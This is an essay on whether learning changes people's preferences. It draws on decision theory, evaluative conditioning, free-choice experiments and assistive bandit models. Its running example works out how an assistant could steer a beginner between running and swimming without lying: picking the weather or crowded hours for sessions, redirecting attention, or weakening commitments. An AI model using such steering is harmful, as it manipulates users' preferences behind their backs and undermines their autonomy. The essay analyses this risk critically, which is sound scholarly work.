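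running: (1 + 7) / (2 + 8) = 0.8

swimming: (1 + 0) / (2 + 2) = 0.25

If a person only wants a pleasant hour, they will now prefer running, but they still want the same thing they wanted before.

The beginner did the arithmetic correctly but treated these outings as a fair sample of running and swimming, when the assistant had in effect picked the weather for them. A naive learner makes much the same mistake about other agents. If the beginner found out how the assistant drew up the schedule, they should discount the sunny runs, and a preference based only on those estimates should weaken. If the preference persisted, it would need some other explanation, such as skill, habit or a real change of taste.

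The assistant could also influence how the beginner interprets their experiences, for example by persuading them that early runs are always unpleasant and don't indicate what later ones will be like. A bad run would then hardly count against running, though a bad swim would still count against swimming. This change in the beginner's conditional beliefs falls under Jeffrey conditioning, and it also corresponds to the prior, one of the settings of a learning rule. Here too, the beginner's fundamental desires can stay fixed.

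In the algorithm LOQA, the shaper influences the learner by changing the learner's action values. If those values are beliefs about returns, the shaper changes the learner's derived preferences in the standard way, by changing its beliefs. The same is true of a person only if their learned values are also beliefs.

### Learned values as forecasts

The case for calling a learned value a belief starts from the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which moves the learned value, V, toward each new reward. If the learning rate α is 1 after the first outing, 1/2 after the second, 1/3 after the third and so on, V is the average of the rewards so far. Rewards of 4, 8 and 6 would give values of 4, 6 and 6.

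A learned value such as V(swim) can be wrong, and further experience can correct it. For example, V(swim) may be too low for a beginner who has only swum in cold water. A fundamental preference, such as preferring warm water to cold for its own sake, can't be wrong in this way because it isn't a prediction that a swim could disprove.

V can be accurate or inaccurate about something, which is a better reason to count it as a belief than the way it responds to surprise. That response also resembles the philosopher Peter Railton's account of belief, quoted in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 53* (2018). For Railton, a belief involves confidence in a representation. That confidence produces expectations, and it grows or shrinks as later experience meets or violates them. But Railton makes a similar claim about desire, so learning from disappointed expectations can't be what distinguishes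 beliefs from desires.

The forecast reading makes wanting depend closely on belief, which might seem odd. David Lewis argued in 1988 that Bayesian decision theory rules out one such link, the thesis that how much a rational person desires something matches their beliefs about its value. *Desire Expectation Invariance* replies that Lewis's argument relied on a false assumption. In any case, the forecast reading requires much less than that thesis, because it concerns only what the beginner wants as a means to reward, not where their fundamental desires come from.

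V(run) tracks how rewarding running is, whatever makes it rewarding. If the beginner came to enjoy being out of breath for its own sake, r would go up, V(run) would follow, and the new estimate would be accurate. Showing that learned values are beliefs therefore doesn't show that only beliefs changed, because an estimate can change when the thing it estimates changes.

This view is harder to defend when a person stores a value without forecasting any particular outcome. The lecture slides *dual process theory contra decision theory* distinguish goal-directed processes, in which a person acts on a belief about an action's outcome and a desire for that outcome, from habitual ones, in which reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and an action. In a habitual process, the person need not represent the outcome.

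Suppose the beginner runs to get a pastry at a café on the route, and the café closes. If their running is goal-directed, they can stop as soon as they hear the news. Suppose instead that their running depends on a stored value of 8, with a learning rate of 0.1, and that a run without the pastry brings no reward. The value then takes seven runs to drop below 4, so they may keep running even though they know the café has closed. The stored value is arguably still a forecast of how rewarding running will be. But people's beliefs usually respond to what else they know, and this value doesn't, so calling it a belief means saying that the beginner has two conflicting beliefs about running. If the month only strengthened a link between waking up and putting on shoes, the beginner has no forecast that could be wrong, and the view that only behavior changed describes the case better.

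Stigler and Becker do have an explanation of habit. Making decisions is costly, so it often pays to repeat an old one. In their simplest model, a shopper looks around for a good price and then keeps going back to the same seller, whose price creeps up by a fraction δ with each purchase. If a search costs C and the item costs p, the best number of purchases between searches is approximately

n = √(2C / δp)

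If searching costs $5 and a $10 price rises 1% with each purchase, the shopper should search about once every ten purchases. This explains why someone with fixed tastes would rely on habit, and how a seller could profit by raising prices between searches, but it doesn't make the habit itself a belief.

### Whether the thesis has any content

The main objection to the standard position is that nothing could count against it. Gene Callahan (2001), in an article with the same title as Stigler and Becker's, points out that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and vanilla this year would ordinarily say that their tastes had changed. A defender can reply that the outcomes that matter are "ice cream I enjoy" and "ice cream I don't enjoy", and that this person has always preferred the former and has now learned that vanilla provides it. Similarly, a defender can say that the beginner always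 preferred exercise they would enjoy, and even that the businessman in Dietrich and List, who turns to charity after surviving a plane crash, always wanted a worthwhile life and only now learned what makes one. If outcomes can include anything about how a person responds to them, every apparent change in taste can be redescribed this way, and the claim that tastes never change gives us no information about the person.

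Part of the trouble is that standard decision theory essentially confines uncertainty to the state of the world and leaves out uncertainty about how valuable the consequences are (Bradley 2015, *Decision Theory with a Human Face*). It has no natural way to describe a beginner who knows exactly what a run involves but not how much it is worth to them. The theorist has to treat the beginner's own reaction as a feature of the world. That can be reasonable when the question is whether their knees will hurt, but it is much less so when the question is whether a solitary hour on the road is worth having, which they may not have decided yet.

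The classical conditioning model still rules out some behavior, because Bayes' rule restricts how beliefs can change. Before the officer read the draft, the student gave a discouraging verdict a 0.6 chance and an encouraging one a 0.4 chance. Their average expected probability of acceptance afterward was 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.4, the same as before. A Bayesian who expected to become less confident on average would have to lower their confidence now. The model therefore has trouble explaining a recovering drinker who stays out of a bar because they foresee wanting wine once inside, but don't expect to learn anything about wine there. It also has trouble with someone who keeps switching back and forth between two preferences, since they would need fresh evidence for each switch.

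Stigler and Becker's version is harder to refute with these tests. A stock of skill can grow in a way that everyone foresees, so a predictable change in behavior doesn't contradict their theory. But nobody can directly observe a stock of euphoric capital or the shadow price of social distinction, and each such quantity gives the theorist another way to explain behavior that doesn't seem to fit. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis can't be proved directly, and even call it "trivial", since it merely amounts to applying standard economic logic as widely as possible.

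They reply that the approach is also demanding, because it limits the explanations an economist can use. An economist who can appeal to a change of taste whenever a model fails can explain anything and has no reason to look further. Explanations based on changes in prices and incomes have to obey constraints, such as the rule that people buy less of something when it costs more. The approach also produces predictions. For example, a tax should reduce addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good less than their use of a beneficially addictive one. Fashions should concentrate in things that other people can see and that wear out fairly soon, which is why there are fashions in clothes but not in car pistons.

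This is a good reason to look for changes in belief and ability before concluding that an assistant changed what someone wants. A researcher who assumed fixed tastes would check the weather on the beginner's outings, how much their running had improved and what the assistant had told them. Someone who simply said "they came to like running" would miss these details. But such details may not explain the change. Bradley replies to Stigler and Becker that the assumptions about belief needed to keep tastes fixed may be as ad hoc as the assumptions about taste they replace. Heroin, for example, acts on the brain, so if preferences are states of the brain, there is an obvious way it could change them. Someone who says that heroin only depletes a stock of euphoric capital has to explain why it doesn't also change preferences.

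Stigler and Becker propose choosing between stable and changing tastes by asking which assumption is more productive for economics. By that standard, economists could be right to assume fixed tastes when predicting how a million people will respond to a cigarette tax, even if some of those people now fundamentally want something they didn't want before.

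## The view that learning can change fundamental preferences

Dietrich and List suspect that economists have kept tastes fixed partly because they had no equally simple model in which tastes change, and they try to supply one. Bradley's generalized conditioning already allows for new fundamental desires, but it starts from a given change and determines what else must change with it. Dietrich and List try to explain where the change comes from.

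On this view, every option has many dimensions, but only some of them motivate a given person at a given time. A form of exercise can be more or less healthy, sociable, cheap and close to home. Someone might know how swimming rates on all of these and choose it purely for their health. If they then start to care about company as well, their preferences can change without their learning anything new.

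### A reversal with no new belief

Let S be the set of dimensions that currently motivate the person, and let v_j(x_j) be the value they put on option x's position on dimension j. The utility of x is then

u_S(x) = Σ v_j(x_j), summed over the dimensions j in S

Suppose the beginner can either swim alone or join a running club. Swimming is a little better for their health, but the club offers company.

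| | Health | Company | Total if only health motivates | Total if both motivate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Running club | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the beginner cares only about health, they prefer swimming to the club, 3 to 2. Once company also motivates them, they prefer the club, 4 to 3. They knew from the start that the club was sociable and the pool wasn't, so their beliefs about the two activities haven't changed.

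An assistant could bring this about without changing the schedule. After each outing, it might ask whom the beginner talked to or show them a photo of the club having breakfast together. It might also stop displaying their heart rate. Everything in the messages could be true and already known to the beginner. If the messages made company matter to the beginner, the beginner would switch to the club.

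Politicians have long used the same technique. The political scientist William Riker called it heresthetics, which means winning support by getting voters to think about policies along different dimensions. Dietrich and List point to American elections, in which class strongly predicted how people voted in 1960 and race had largely replaced it by 2000. They also mention drivers who lost interest in SUVs when climate change became a political issue, though everyone had always known that SUVs use a lot of fuel. These cases illustrate the model but provide little evidence for it. Voting patterns could have shifted because the parties changed their positions over those forty years, and fuel prices rose while SUVs were becoming less popular. Dietrich and List presume that some change in preference would remain after controlling for fuel prices, but they don't test this.

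### What the model rules out

The first of the model's two axioms is that a person is indifferent between two options that are alike on every dimension that motivates them. If only health motivates the beginner, they won't care which of two equally healthy activities they do, even if one is much more sociable.

In a simplified version of the second axiom, starting to care about a dimension can change someone's preference between two options only if the options differ on that dimension. For example, caring about company can't reverse the beginner's preference between two equally solitary activities. The official version is weaker. It applies only when the preference changes no matter which further dimensions start to motivate the person, and then requires the options to differ on at least one of those dimensions.

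Dietrich and List prove that these axioms are equivalent to adding up values as the table does, provided that two conditions hold. The person's preferences must have no sudden jumps, and at least three dimensions must each be able to make the person prefer one option to another when nothing else motivates them. Under these conditions, the axioms hold if and only if the person has one fixed value function for each dimension and always ranks options by their total value on the dimensions that motivate them. The example has only two dimensions, but it still satisfies the axioms, because totals of this kind do so for any number of dimensions.

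The theorem greatly restricts how a person's preferences can vary with the set of dimensions that motivate them. With ten dimensions, there are 1,024 possible sets of motivating dimensions, and a person could in principle have an unrelated ranking of options for each. Under the axioms, ten value functions determine all 1,024 rankings.

It also limits what an assistant could achieve by directing attention. Suppose running alone scores 1 on health and 0 on company. The club scores higher on both, so the beginner would never prefer running alone, whichever dimensions motivated them. If neither did, they would be indifferent.

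Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, drop the requirement that values add up. In their theory, each option has or lacks certain properties, and a person's fixed "weighing relation" ranks combinations of those properties. The appeal of company could then depend on another property, such as whether the activity is slow enough for conversation. Because this version allows more kinds of preference, it raises the same worry as fixed tastes, that the theory could explain anything. Dietrich and List reply that it makes testable predictions once a researcher adds an assumption about what can motivate people. For instance, if at most three properties can motivate someone at once, an option can have only eight combinations of them, so the person can't sort options into nine distinct ranks.

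They leave open what makes a property motivating. It could be attention, emotional response, a fuller understanding of what the property is like, or simply being aware of it. If attention is enough, an assistant might change what the beginner wants with a few notifications, but if the beginner has to understand what running with others is like, they will probably have to go to the club.

### Whether attention is only more information

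Someone who thinks tastes are fixed could reply that the photo of the breakfast did give the beginner information, or at least reminded them of something they already knew. This is plausible while learning is adding new dimensions, because starting to care about something often looks like noticing it.

Explaining a changed preference by new information is less plausible when a dimension stops motivating someone. Suppose the assistant goes back to showing heart rates and the beginner stops caring about company. They now prefer swimming again, 3 to 2, although they have forgotten nothing and can still describe how friendly the club is. Dietrich and List give the example of a poor person who becomes rich and no longer cares how a policy affects the poor, while remembering everything they knew about poverty. To explain this change by information, one would have to find something the person learned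 that made poverty less important by their old standards, and there may be no such fact.

The defender's best reply is that people can know something without using it. A swimmer who says "I'd forgotten how lonely the pool is" may really have forgotten. One could check by asking the beginner to describe both activities in full right before they choose. If company then matters to them again, they probably did need a reminder. If they mention the company and still don't care about it, no information is missing and the defender needs another explanation.

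Some examples don't pass this check so easily. In Dietrich and List, a person who has had gallstones starts choosing food for its healthiness and stops caring whether it tastes rich. But people who get gallstones also learn that rich food can hurt them, so this person's new preference may be derived from an old dislike of pain.

### Whether the change is fundamental

Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), agree that fundamental preferences can change, but doubt that this model shows how. They count a preference as fundamental if no other preference grounds or justifies it. In the example, the beginner's preference for the club follows from the values in the table and from company now motivating them. Those values never changed, since company was worth 2 to the beginner whenever it motivated them.

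Dietrich and List note that one could treat the weighing relation as a stable preference over options as the person perceives them. A change in what motivates someone would then be a change in how they see the options. They leave it to psychologists to decide whether to describe it this way or as a change in preference.

The disagreement is partly verbal. The beginner's preference between swimming and the club changed, and it can be fundamental in the usual sense because it needn't rest on beliefs about what either leads to. But the objection also exposes a real limit. Suppose being out of breath is worth −2 to the beginner. The assistant could get them to stop minding it by drawing their attention elsewhere, which would raise its contribution from −2 to 0, but could never get them to like it for its own sake, because that would require a new value function. Strohmaier and Messerli make the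 same point about a student who always ranks courses with a lot of mathematics below courses with nothing to recommend them. No shift in what motivates this student could make them keen on mathematics, yet people do sometimes become keen on things they used to hate.

### How an experience could overturn a preference

Strohmaier and Messerli propose a model in which experience can reverse the preferences themselves. They start from a puzzle about two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Both see a patient die, but they already knew that patients die and roughly how it would feel, so neither learns anything relevant to the choice. Doyle now prefers physics and switches to it, while Paris stays in medicine.

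In the model, Doyle and Paris differ in commitment, which is how hard a preference is to dislodge. Doyle's commitment to preferring medicine is 6 and Paris's is 8. An experience has two parts, the preference it suggests and its intensity. Here the experience suggests preferring physics over medicine with an intensity of 7, which exceeds Doyle's commitment but not Paris's.

Commitment to a preference is different from its strength. A fickle lover may desperately want one person on Monday and another on Wednesday. Conversely, most people would make little effort to have $1,010 in the bank instead of $1,000, but it might take a religious conversion to make them prefer the smaller sum.

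Changing one preference usually means changing others, since a ranking has to stay consistent. The person is supposed to adopt whichever ranking fits the experience while giving up the least total commitment, and to change only if

intensity of the experience ≥ total commitment to the preferences given up

Suppose the beginner ranks swimming first, cycling second and running last. Their commitment is 3 to swimming over running, 2 to swimming over cycling and 1 to cycling over running. Then they have an exhilarating run, which suggests preferring running to swimming. Leaving out ties, they could do so in three ways:

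| New ranking, best first | Preferences given up | Total commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Running, swimming, cycling | Swimming over running, cycling over running | 4 |
| Cycling, running, swimming | Swimming over running, swimming over cycling | 5 |
| Running, cycling, swimming | All three | 6 |

If the run has an intensity of 5, the beginner adopts the ranking with running first, swimming second and cycling last. If its intensity is 3.5, their ranking stays the same. An intensity of 3.5 is more than their commitment to swimming over running, but they would also have to give up their preference for cycling over running, and the run isn't intense enough to overcome both.

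This gives anyone who wants to steer the beginner a second way to do so. An assistant could arrange a more intense run, or it could first weaken the beginner's commitment to swimming. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that social pressure and institutions might affect commitments, and that a friend with good taste could make someone more committed to a favorite band without making them like it more. But they leave open what determines commitment in general.

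That gap matters for a month of running. As the model stands, each experience has to overcome the person's commitments by itself, so thirty mildly pleasant runs would change nothing unless they also weakened those commitments. Yet gradual changes of taste seem at least as common as sudden ones. The model also requires intensity and commitment to be measured on the same scale, and there is no established way to measure either. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest approximating intensity by how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Without such an independent measure, a researcher could infer that Doyle's experience was intense enough only from Doyle's change of course.

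Cohen and Axelrod's 1984 model, which Strohmaier and Messerli describe, handles gradual change more naturally. Its agent adopts a policy, sees how it turns out, and changes its preferences when the result is better or worse than it expected. The gap between result and expectation is similar to r − V in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but it changes what the agent wants, not just an estimate.

### Liking things for the company they keep

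Models like these show that learning could change what people want for its own sake. The most direct evidence on whether it does comes from evaluative conditioning. In a typical experiment, a researcher repeatedly shows people a fairly neutral image together with something pleasant or unpleasant, then asks how much they like the image. People usually come to like it more after pleasant pairings and less after unpleasant ones.

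*A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects* compared how 42 people rated stimuli before and after some of the stimuli were paired with something positive or negative. Ratings rose for stimuli paired with something positive and fell, by a smaller amount, for those paired with something negative. Ratings of unpaired stimuli changed only in that the most extreme ones became more moderate. This is regression to the mean, which happens whenever a first measurement is noisy, and it is why such experiments need unpaired stimuli for comparison.

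The effect also appears in larger samples. In *Loneliness and the persistence of fear*, about 1,000 people liked images most after positive pairings, less after neutral ones and least after frightening ones. In *Examining the impact of distance as a contextual cue in evaluative conditioning*, Hughes, Mattavelli and De Houwer (2018) found changes in liking in all five of their preregistered studies, which had a total of 747 participants. The changes appeared in both stated opinions and indirect measures. But pairing doesn't always both raise and lower liking. In *Shaping attitudes toward body-related cues via evaluative conditioning*, 143 people came to like cues more after seeing them with average-weight bodies, but their liking for cues paired with obese bodies didn't change significantly.

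An assistant that schedules runs on fine mornings and swims on cold evenings uses a version of this procedure. The beginner may come to believe that runs are usually pleasant, but may also come to like running itself more because it was paired with pleasant mornings.

One could still argue that the pairings are information. The symbolic perspective holds that people treat a pairing as a sign that two things are alike, so someone who sees an image next to a puppy in effect concludes that the image is good too. Hughes and colleagues tested this by varying the distance between paired stimuli, assuming that nearness would suggest similarity and distance difference. Absolute distance affected how much liking changed, but relative distance didn't, and they concluded that the results did not strongly support the perspective. So pairings might work partly by conveying information, but it's far from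 clear that this is all they do.

Some evidence suggests that the new liking can outlast the experience that produced it. *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* combined seven experiments, including some in which people's own actions linked a neutral stimulus with a liked or disliked one. These links strongly changed what people liked. The researchers then tried extinction, which broadly means presenting the stimulus or allowing the action without the consequence people had learned to associate with it. They found little evidence that this reduced the changes in liking. If the liking had only been an expectation that something good was about to happen, it should have faded when good things stopped happening. Ratings did fall in the one experiment that tried to reverse the effect of people's actions by switching the liked and disliked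 stimuli. A beginner whose liking for running works this way might keep it through a month of gray mornings and lose it only if running became unpleasant.

These experiments mostly concern simple stimuli, and rating an image slightly higher is a much smaller change than adopting a new outlook on life. Still, liking one image more than another is often a very good example of a fundamental preference, because people usually want to look at the image they like for its own sake. If pairings can change such a preference, then some fundamental preferences can change, though perhaps only trivial ones.

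### Liking what one has chosen

People may also come to like something because they chose it. The standard test is the free-choice experiment, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rank a set of items such as art prints, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank the whole set again. Researchers add the number of places the chosen item rose to the number the rejected item fell. This total, called the spread, is usually positive. The usual explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about the good points of what they rejected and the bad points of what they chose, which is called cognitive dissonance, and so they adjust their liking to fit the choice.

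Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that a positive spread can appear even if nobody's preferences change. The first ranking measures people's preferences imperfectly, and the choice gives more information about those preferences. Researchers then use that choice to decide whether each person's changes in ranking count as positive or negative.

Suppose 100 people each rank print A seventh and print B ninth. For 75 of them, this is accurate. The other 25 were careless and actually like B as their seventh favorite and A as their ninth. Everyone chooses the print they really prefer, and everyone ranks accurately the second time. The 75 who choose A have a spread of 0. The 25 who choose B move it up two places and A down two places, for a spread of 4. The average is

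(75 × 0 + 25 × 4) / 100 = 1

so it looks as though choosing changed people's preferences, when in fact they stayed exactly the same.

A control group that never chooses doesn't necessarily help. Researchers often left out the participants, typically about a quarter, who chose the item they had ranked lower, but couldn't identify the corresponding people in the control group. In this example, the spread (A's rise plus B's fall) is 0 for the 75 remaining choosers. In a similar control group of 100, 75 people have a spread of 0 and 25 have a spread of −4, for an average of −1. The choosers still seem to have changed by 1 more than the controls.

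Chen and Risen therefore had some participants rank the items twice before choosing. These participants also showed a spread, which the choice couldn't have caused because it hadn't happened yet. Any real effect of choosing has to be in addition to this spread. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), found that Chen and Risen's general theorem is incorrect as stated, though part of it can be recovered. Spread therefore isn't guaranteed under all the conditions Chen and Risen described, but the artifact is still a real risk because the example above doesn't depend on the theorem.

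Later experiments tried to remove the artifact. Some used the order that Chen and Risen had introduced, and others had people make a "blind" choice, in which they believed they were choosing but couldn't be guided by what they already liked. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* pooled the first four results of this kind and found an effect that was substantially smaller than in the older literature but still statistically significant. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 artifact-free studies with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that unpublished failures explained it.

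An effect of this size is easy to miss in a single study. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression*, for example, found no significant change among 44 people who made blind choices between landscapes. But the effect can apparently last. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment in which people still rated holiday destinations higher three years after choosing them, unless a computer had told them what to choose.

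*Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) reports a large preregistered experiment that found no such effect. Participants first chose between two lotteries for real money. One was lottery *a*, and the other was plainly better or plainly worse. The researchers randomly decided which, and so determined what nearly anyone who wanted more money would choose. For example, if *a* paid £10 with a probability of one half, the worse lottery might pay £8 with the same probability. Participants later chose between *a* and a third lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. They picked *a* almost equally often whether they had earlier chosen it or rejected it.

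This doesn't refute the 43 studies, because the choices were so different. Someone who takes £10 over £8 gives up nothing and has no discomfort to relieve. Alós-Ferrer and Granic deliberately left out choices with tradeoffs, the kind dissonance theory is about. But their result suggests that picking something isn't enough on its own to make people want it more, at least when its value is as clear as a sum of money.

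Together, these results suggest that an assistant that orders the beginner to run may have less effect on what they like than one that lets them choose between a run and a swim, as long as the choice isn't too obviously rigged. The assistant that seems to respect the beginner's preferences more would then have more influence over them. This is only a guess, since nobody appears to have tested it with exercise.

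Choice-induced change also supports the view less clearly than conditioning does, because people may infer what they like from what they have done. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo, forgets that it was on special offer, and concludes that they must like it. The shopper has a new and possibly false belief about their own tastes, but the tastes themselves may not have changed. An average effect of 0.40 could come from dissonance, from such inferences or from both, and we can't tell from the average how much each contributes.

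### Which intervention is most serious

If learning can change what people fundamentally want, then changing what the learner registers as reward is the most serious of the three interventions. If miserable evenings at the pool have left a beginner with a low estimate of swimming, a few ordinary swims can correct it. But if the assistant has made company matter to the beginner, a session with the club is worth 4 to them and a swim is still worth 3. They are not mistaken in preferring the club, so further experience only confirms their new preference.

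The person may also lose the preferences that would have made them object to the change. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve imagines Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and acquire a banker's values. On a scale from 0 for the worst life to 1 for the best, Paul the artist rates that future 0.3, but after the change he may rate the same life 1. Voorhoeve argues that people have an important interest in having the preferences they want to have, and that judging the change only by the banker's satisfaction would ignore the artist's interest. Similarly, a beginner who would have hated to become someone who lives for running might be delighted with the result, but their delight wouldn't settle whether the assistant had wronged them.

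Rewards can also displace what someone already cares about. Dietrich and List cite Richard Titmuss's comparison of unpaid blood donors in Britain with paid donors in the United States, which suggested that focusing on the money can make people lose sight of the good they are doing. If the assistant paid the beginner for each session with the club, the beginner might stop caring about the other members' company, and would then value the club less after the payments ended than before they began.

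It is harder to say whether changing the settings of a person's learning changes their fundamental preferences. Later experience can still correct estimates formed at a higher learning rate. But if commitments work roughly as Strohmaier and Messerli suppose, they are settings too, and if they were weakened, the next intense experience could change a person's fundamental preferences.

On this view, choosing a person's experiences can also change their fundamental preferences, because evaluative conditioning requires only control over which things happen together. An assistant that only set the timetable could change how much the beginner likes running for its own sake. It could do so by accident, by scheduling the runs on the days with the best weather.

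## Steering people who are still finding out what they want

An assistant can change someone's preferences only if they already have some. The beginner has barely swum or run, so at the start of the month they may not know how much they would enjoy either. If so, an assistant that sets their schedule is steering how they discover their preferences. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) built a formal model of this situation in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. They meant it as a theory of how to help, but it can also be used to work out how an assistant could do harm.

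### The assistive bandit

A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a problem of repeated choice. Each option, or "arm", pays off with a probability the player doesn't know, and each turn reveals only the payoff of the arm the player tried. The player therefore has to divide their turns between learning about the arms and using the one that looks best. In the beginner's case, the arms are running and swimming, and the payoff is 1 if a session is enjoyable and 0 otherwise.

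In the assistive version, the person begins each round by looking back over their sessions so far and asking for an activity. The assistant sees the request and decides which activity the person will do. It knows what the person asked for and did in earlier rounds, but it never learns whether they enjoyed any of it. The person then does the activity and finds out how enjoyable it is.

Chan and colleagues measure success by regret. If μ* is the average payoff of the best arm and μ(a) is the average payoff of arm a, then the regret after T rounds is

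R(T) = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ)), summed over rounds t = 1 to T

Suppose from now on that the beginner would enjoy 50% of runs and 70% of swims. Each run adds 0.2 to the regret and each swim adds nothing, so thirty runs produce a regret of 6, which means the beginner has missed six enjoyable sessions on average. Regret in this sense isn't a feeling, and a beginner who never learns what swimming could have been like may be content.

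Helping someone who already knows what they like is fairly easy. If they request their favorite more often than anything else, the assistant can schedule whatever they have requested most, and it will make only a finite number of mistakes on average, however long the arrangement lasts. Helping someone who is still learning is harder. The assistant sees no payoffs, and even in an ordinary bandit, where the player sees the payoff of each choice, the best strategy's regret keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

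### Which learners an assistant can help

An assistant can still help a person who mostly asks for whatever has gone best so far. Chan and colleagues prove that, for any such person, some assistant can make the average regret per round shrink toward zero (their Proposition 2). It does this by making sure the person keeps trying every option.

For example, the assistant could ignore the beginner's requests on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and alternate between a run and a swim on those days. On all other days, it would schedule the activity the beginner has requested most often. There are 10 trial days in the first 100 days and 100 in the first 10,000, so trials take up a shrinking share of the schedule but never stop. The beginner's average for running therefore approaches 0.5 and their average for swimming approaches 0.7. From some point on, they ask for swimming most often, and the assistant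 schedules it nearly every day.

Without the trial days, the same assistant can lock in a mistake (Proposition 4). Chan and colleagues show this with a 1½-arm bandit, in which the person knows the average payoff of one option but not of the other. The person is greedy, always asking for the option with the higher estimated payoff, and the assistant always schedules the most frequent request. Once the person asks for the known option and the assistant agrees, the person learns nothing about the other option, so they keep asking for the known one and its lead in the count of requests grows. This can happen even when the unknown option is better, and the pair then loses the same amount in every round.

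An assistant that copies people's frequent requests works when they know their tastes and occasionally make mistakes, because random mistakes cancel out over a long record. But when someone is still learning what they like, an early mistake determines which evidence they get later, so their mistakes don't cancel out.

The third result concerns "win-stay, lose-shift", a simple strategy of repeating an activity after a good session and switching after a bad one. It works poorly for someone learning alone. With the numbers above, the beginner would switch after half of their runs and 30% of their swims, so they would spend three eighths of their sessions running, no matter how long they continued. But they are very easy to help, because their requests reveal their rewards. After a swim, they ask to swim again if they enjoyed it and to run if they didn't. The assistant therefore knows as much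 as if it had seen the rewards itself, and can follow the best available bandit strategy on the beginner's behalf (Proposition 5).

Simulations supported this. With four options and 50 rounds, a win-stay, lose-shift player with an assistant had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy. Across a range of strategies, assisted regret was lower when the player's first five requests carried more information about which option was best, with a correlation of −0.82. So a person who learns well alone isn't necessarily the easiest to help. Requests that reveal more about what a person wants would presumably also help an assistant designed to sell running shoes.

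### Explore, observe, exploit

Chan and colleagues also studied an arrangement in which the assistant moves first. In each round it either picks an option itself or lets the person pick, and it learns what the person would choose only when it lets them pick. They trained neural networks to play the assistant, and the resulting behavior usually had three stages. The assistant first explored, trying the options about equally often so that the person could form good estimates. Then it observed, letting the person choose. Finally it exploited what it had learned by picking the option the person seemed to like best.

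For the beginner, this might mean ten days of alternating runs and swims, five days of free choice, and two weeks of whichever they chose more often. The alternating days come first because requests made before the person has tried anything contain little information. When the simulated person already knew the payoffs, the assistant skipped the first stage and began by watching.

An assistant that wrongly assumed this kind of knowledge left the simulated person worse off than with no help, for every learning strategy but one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple strategies in place of actual human behavior, and they leave open how far the results apply to real people.

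Later extensions make the simulated person more realistic. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, gave the person a bias toward safe options, which the assistant tried to correct. The assistant could see which kind of result each choice produced, but not what it was worth to the person. When the riskier option was better, the average return rose from 82.0 to 84.1, which was not statistically significant. When the safer option was better, the correction lowered the average return from 161.4 to 159.2, so an assistant that treats a person's caution as a mistake can leave them worse off.

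*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a system that recommends one option at a time and sees only whether the user accepts it. The user keeps a range of plausible values for each option and rejects a recommendation only if some other option's range lies entirely above it. Yao and colleagues proved that the system can still identify the best option, but much more slowly than if it saw the user's rewards. Cutting the chance of error from 10% to 1% takes roughly ten times as many recommendations, compared with roughly twice as many for a system that sees the rewards. Such a user is also harder to trap than a greedy one, because two bad swims would still leave the plausible range for swimming wide enough for them to accept a third.

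Real people seem to fall somewhere between these two kinds of learner. In *Learning by consuming in the lab* (Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues, 2026), people repeatedly chose a style of music and rated what they heard. In the bandit model that best described their choices, they explored at random, but less often over time. They explored more at first when the styles were unfamiliar. This is some evidence that people learn their tastes roughly as a bandit player would. But no assistant took part, so we can't infer from it how well one could help or mislead them.

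### Two bad swims

A small change to the schedule is enough to produce the harmful version of the model. Suppose the beginner has run often enough to know that they enjoy half of their runs. They know nothing about swimming and begin with a uniform prior (every success rate equally likely), so their first estimate is 0.5, as in the earlier tally of outings. The assistant books two trial swims, then schedules whatever the beginner asks for.

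If both swims are bad, the estimate falls to 1/3 after the first and then to

(1 + 0) / (2 + 2) = 0.25

The beginner asks for a run, the assistant agrees, and they never swim again, so the estimate stays where it is.

At ordinary hours, 30% of swims are bad, so the chance of two bad ones is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the assistant books the trial swims for the most crowded hours, when 80% are bad, the chance rises to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The assistant's choice of time has made two bad swims about seven times as likely.

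The beginner might also give up later. Suppose they keep swimming as long as their estimate is at least 0.5, which with this prior means as long as they have had at least as many good swims as bad ones. If they have had equally many, the chance that the bad swims ever get ahead is 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. If they are two good swims ahead, the chance is (3/7)³. At ordinary hours, the probability that they eventually abandon swimming is therefore

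0.09 + 0.42 × 3/7 + 0.49 × (3/7)³ ≈ 0.31

If the first two swims are at crowded hours and the rest at ordinary ones, it is

0.64 + 0.32 × 3/7 + 0.04 × (3/7)³ ≈ 0.78

So a greedy beginner has almost a one in three chance of giving up the better activity even if nobody interferes. The assistant makes this existing weakness worse, and it can do so without lying, refusing a request or knowing how any session went, because it only needs the pool's timetable. The beginner estimates that 25% of swims are good, which is nearly right for the crowded sessions they had, where the true figure is 20%. As with the sunny runs, the trouble is that the assistant picked the sample. Whether this is manipulation depends on what manipulation requires, which is a separate question.

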